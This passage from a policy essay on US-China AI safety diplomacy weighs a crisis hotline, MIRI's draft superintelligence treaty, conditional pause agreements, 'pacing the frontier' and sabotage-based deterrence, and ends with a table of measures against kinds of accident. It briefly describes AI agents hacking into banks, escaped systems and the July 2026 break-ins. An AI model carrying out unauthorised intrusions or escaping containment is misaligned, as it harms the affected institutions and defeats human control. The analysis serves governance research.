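The opposite argument is that a small step reduces the pressure for a large one. A president who has announced a hotline can answer demands for limits by saying that he has already dealt with the problem. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, raised a related doubt about the May summit. The Board of Trade that the two governments planned there seemed to leave out the hardest questions, including export controls and AI, and she asked whether the new "stability" would restrain the rivalry or conceal it.

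The test ban is quite good evidence for this argument. In the 1950s, people campaigned against testing largely because radioactive fallout was getting into their children's milk. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout, and the movement faded. To win over his generals and the Senate, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out about 1,200 of them, roughly twice the number of all their earlier tests. Governments did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. But they might not have concluded one in the 1960s even without the partial treaty, since the dispute over inspections would have remained. Reducing children's exposure to fallout was also worthwhile, even if the arms race continued.

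For AI, the two arguments lead to different predictions. If small steps lead to larger ones, officials are likely to use the channel's early rounds to work on something harder, such as Abiri's proposal on the duties of a developer before it releases a powerful system. If small steps breed complacency, the talks are likely to stay on procedure, and politicians are likely to start citing the channel as a reason to vote against domestic rules. Pollsters could also repeat the September survey about AI companies' efforts to prevent serious harm. A sharp fall in worry, especially among people who had heard of the channel, would support the complacency argument if safety had not improved.

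The next serious accident would be more informative than any poll. Suppose an American AI agent gets into a Chinese bank, the hotline desks work as planned, and the bank is safe again within a day. Officials could conclude that the existing arrangements are enough, or that they should require better containment. One case could not show whether the hotline helped or hindered stronger rules, because a frightening accident produces new rules with or without a hotline. Researchers would need to compare several accidents, including some in countries that don't have one.

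The present channel is probably less dangerous than the complacency argument implies. To do harm, it would have to use up political will that might otherwise have produced a treaty, and neither government has shown much will for one. The danger would grow if the United States came close to passing strong domestic rules.

### What stronger proposals would add

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if developers build it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as many operations as the ban would allow. Owners would have to move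 any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (two ordinary AI servers) to a monitored site.

At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily exceed the draft treaty's limit on training. Better training methods would undermine that limit, as they do any fixed threshold, so the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The treaty would do far more than any minimal measure, since it would halt the race rather than make accidents less likely. But it would require inspectors in thousands of buildings and some way of telling forbidden research from permitted work, and the MIRI researchers themselves acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

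Governments could instead agree now to stop if a warning sign appears later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes audits models above a compute threshold and can order a pause if the risk is unacceptable. Such a treaty is easier to sign than MIRI's, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated expects never to have to pause. But the parties would still have to agree that the warning sign had appeared, at a moment when one of them would lose its lead by pausing.

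If a treaty had listed unauthorised hacking by an AI agent as a warning sign, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have triggered it in the break-ins of July 2026. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. The companies decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. A treaty would give that decision to someone else, and a cautious inspector might have wanted a longer pause. A treaty would also give developers a reason not to look for warning signs, so it would need independent testers and protection for whistleblowers.

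The think tank itself proposes that the two governments discuss "pacing the frontier", meaning deliberately slowing the most advanced development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support this, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The companies probably need the government's help, because competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products may break antitrust law. Anthropic therefore asks for a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective".

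The think tank proposed five results for the September talks. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to the first, an emergency channel, and to another round of talks, but not to a working group on pacing. They have published no definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down, no promise to release research on controlling AI, and no joint statement on loss of control. On 8 September, Bessent had dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

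The think tank replies that pacing depends more on shared fear than on trust, and that the Communist Party probably fears a reckless American laboratory more than its own companies. This is plausible, but Beijing would notice that if both sides slow down equally, China stays behind. The proposal to publish research on controlling AI has better prospects, because a country that published alone would still benefit if developers of open-weight models elsewhere used the results.

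Deterrence needs no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government that sees a rival close to overwhelming AI superiority will sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to gain such superiority. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says something like it already exists. Deterrence would restrain the leading country in a way that none of the small measures can.

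But the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and knows what would provoke an attack. At its September capacity, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 operations in less than a month, so a rival would have little time to find out about it and decide how to respond. A smaller run would be even harder to detect.

Sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous. Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped nearly three times a day because of faulty chips alone. If governments sabotaged each other's data centres, engineers would have to consider an attack whenever they saw a strange failure, and an electrical transformer fire at Horinger could start a conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities. Governments that relied on threats of sabotage would need an incident channel even more than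 they do now, but they would have less reason to believe what they heard on it.

### Which accidents each measure could prevent

In the table, "strong" means a measure would probably prevent or contain most accidents of that kind if both governments carried it out properly, and "partial" means it would help in some cases. Several ratings are for more complete versions of the measures than the two governments have agreed to.

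| Measure | Malfunction mistaken for an attack | Escaped system or cyber incident | Rushed safety work | Dangerous capability without safeguards | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | partial | partial | none | none | Works within hours, if someone with authority answers |
| Incident notices with a right to ask | strong | partial | none | none | Can explain an intrusion the same day, but is too slow for drones |
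| Human control of weapons | partial | none | none | none | A person can stop a false alarm only with time and independent information |
| Conduct rules for ships and drones | partial | none | none | none | The other side can see a breach, but an attacker can fake a distress signal |
| Shared testing practice | none | partial | partial | partial | Ready-made tests are cheaper to run, but nobody has to run them |
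| Satellites, chip registers and location checks | none | none | partial | none | They can correct exaggerated fears, but show capacity and not use |
| Declared training runs and cloud customer checks | partial | partial | partial | none | They tell officials whom to call, but small runs escape notice |
| Export limits on chips | none | none | none | partial | They give defenders time, but their effect on racing could go either way |
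| Export limits on models | none | none | none | partial | They can close off a hosted model, but cannot recall published weights |
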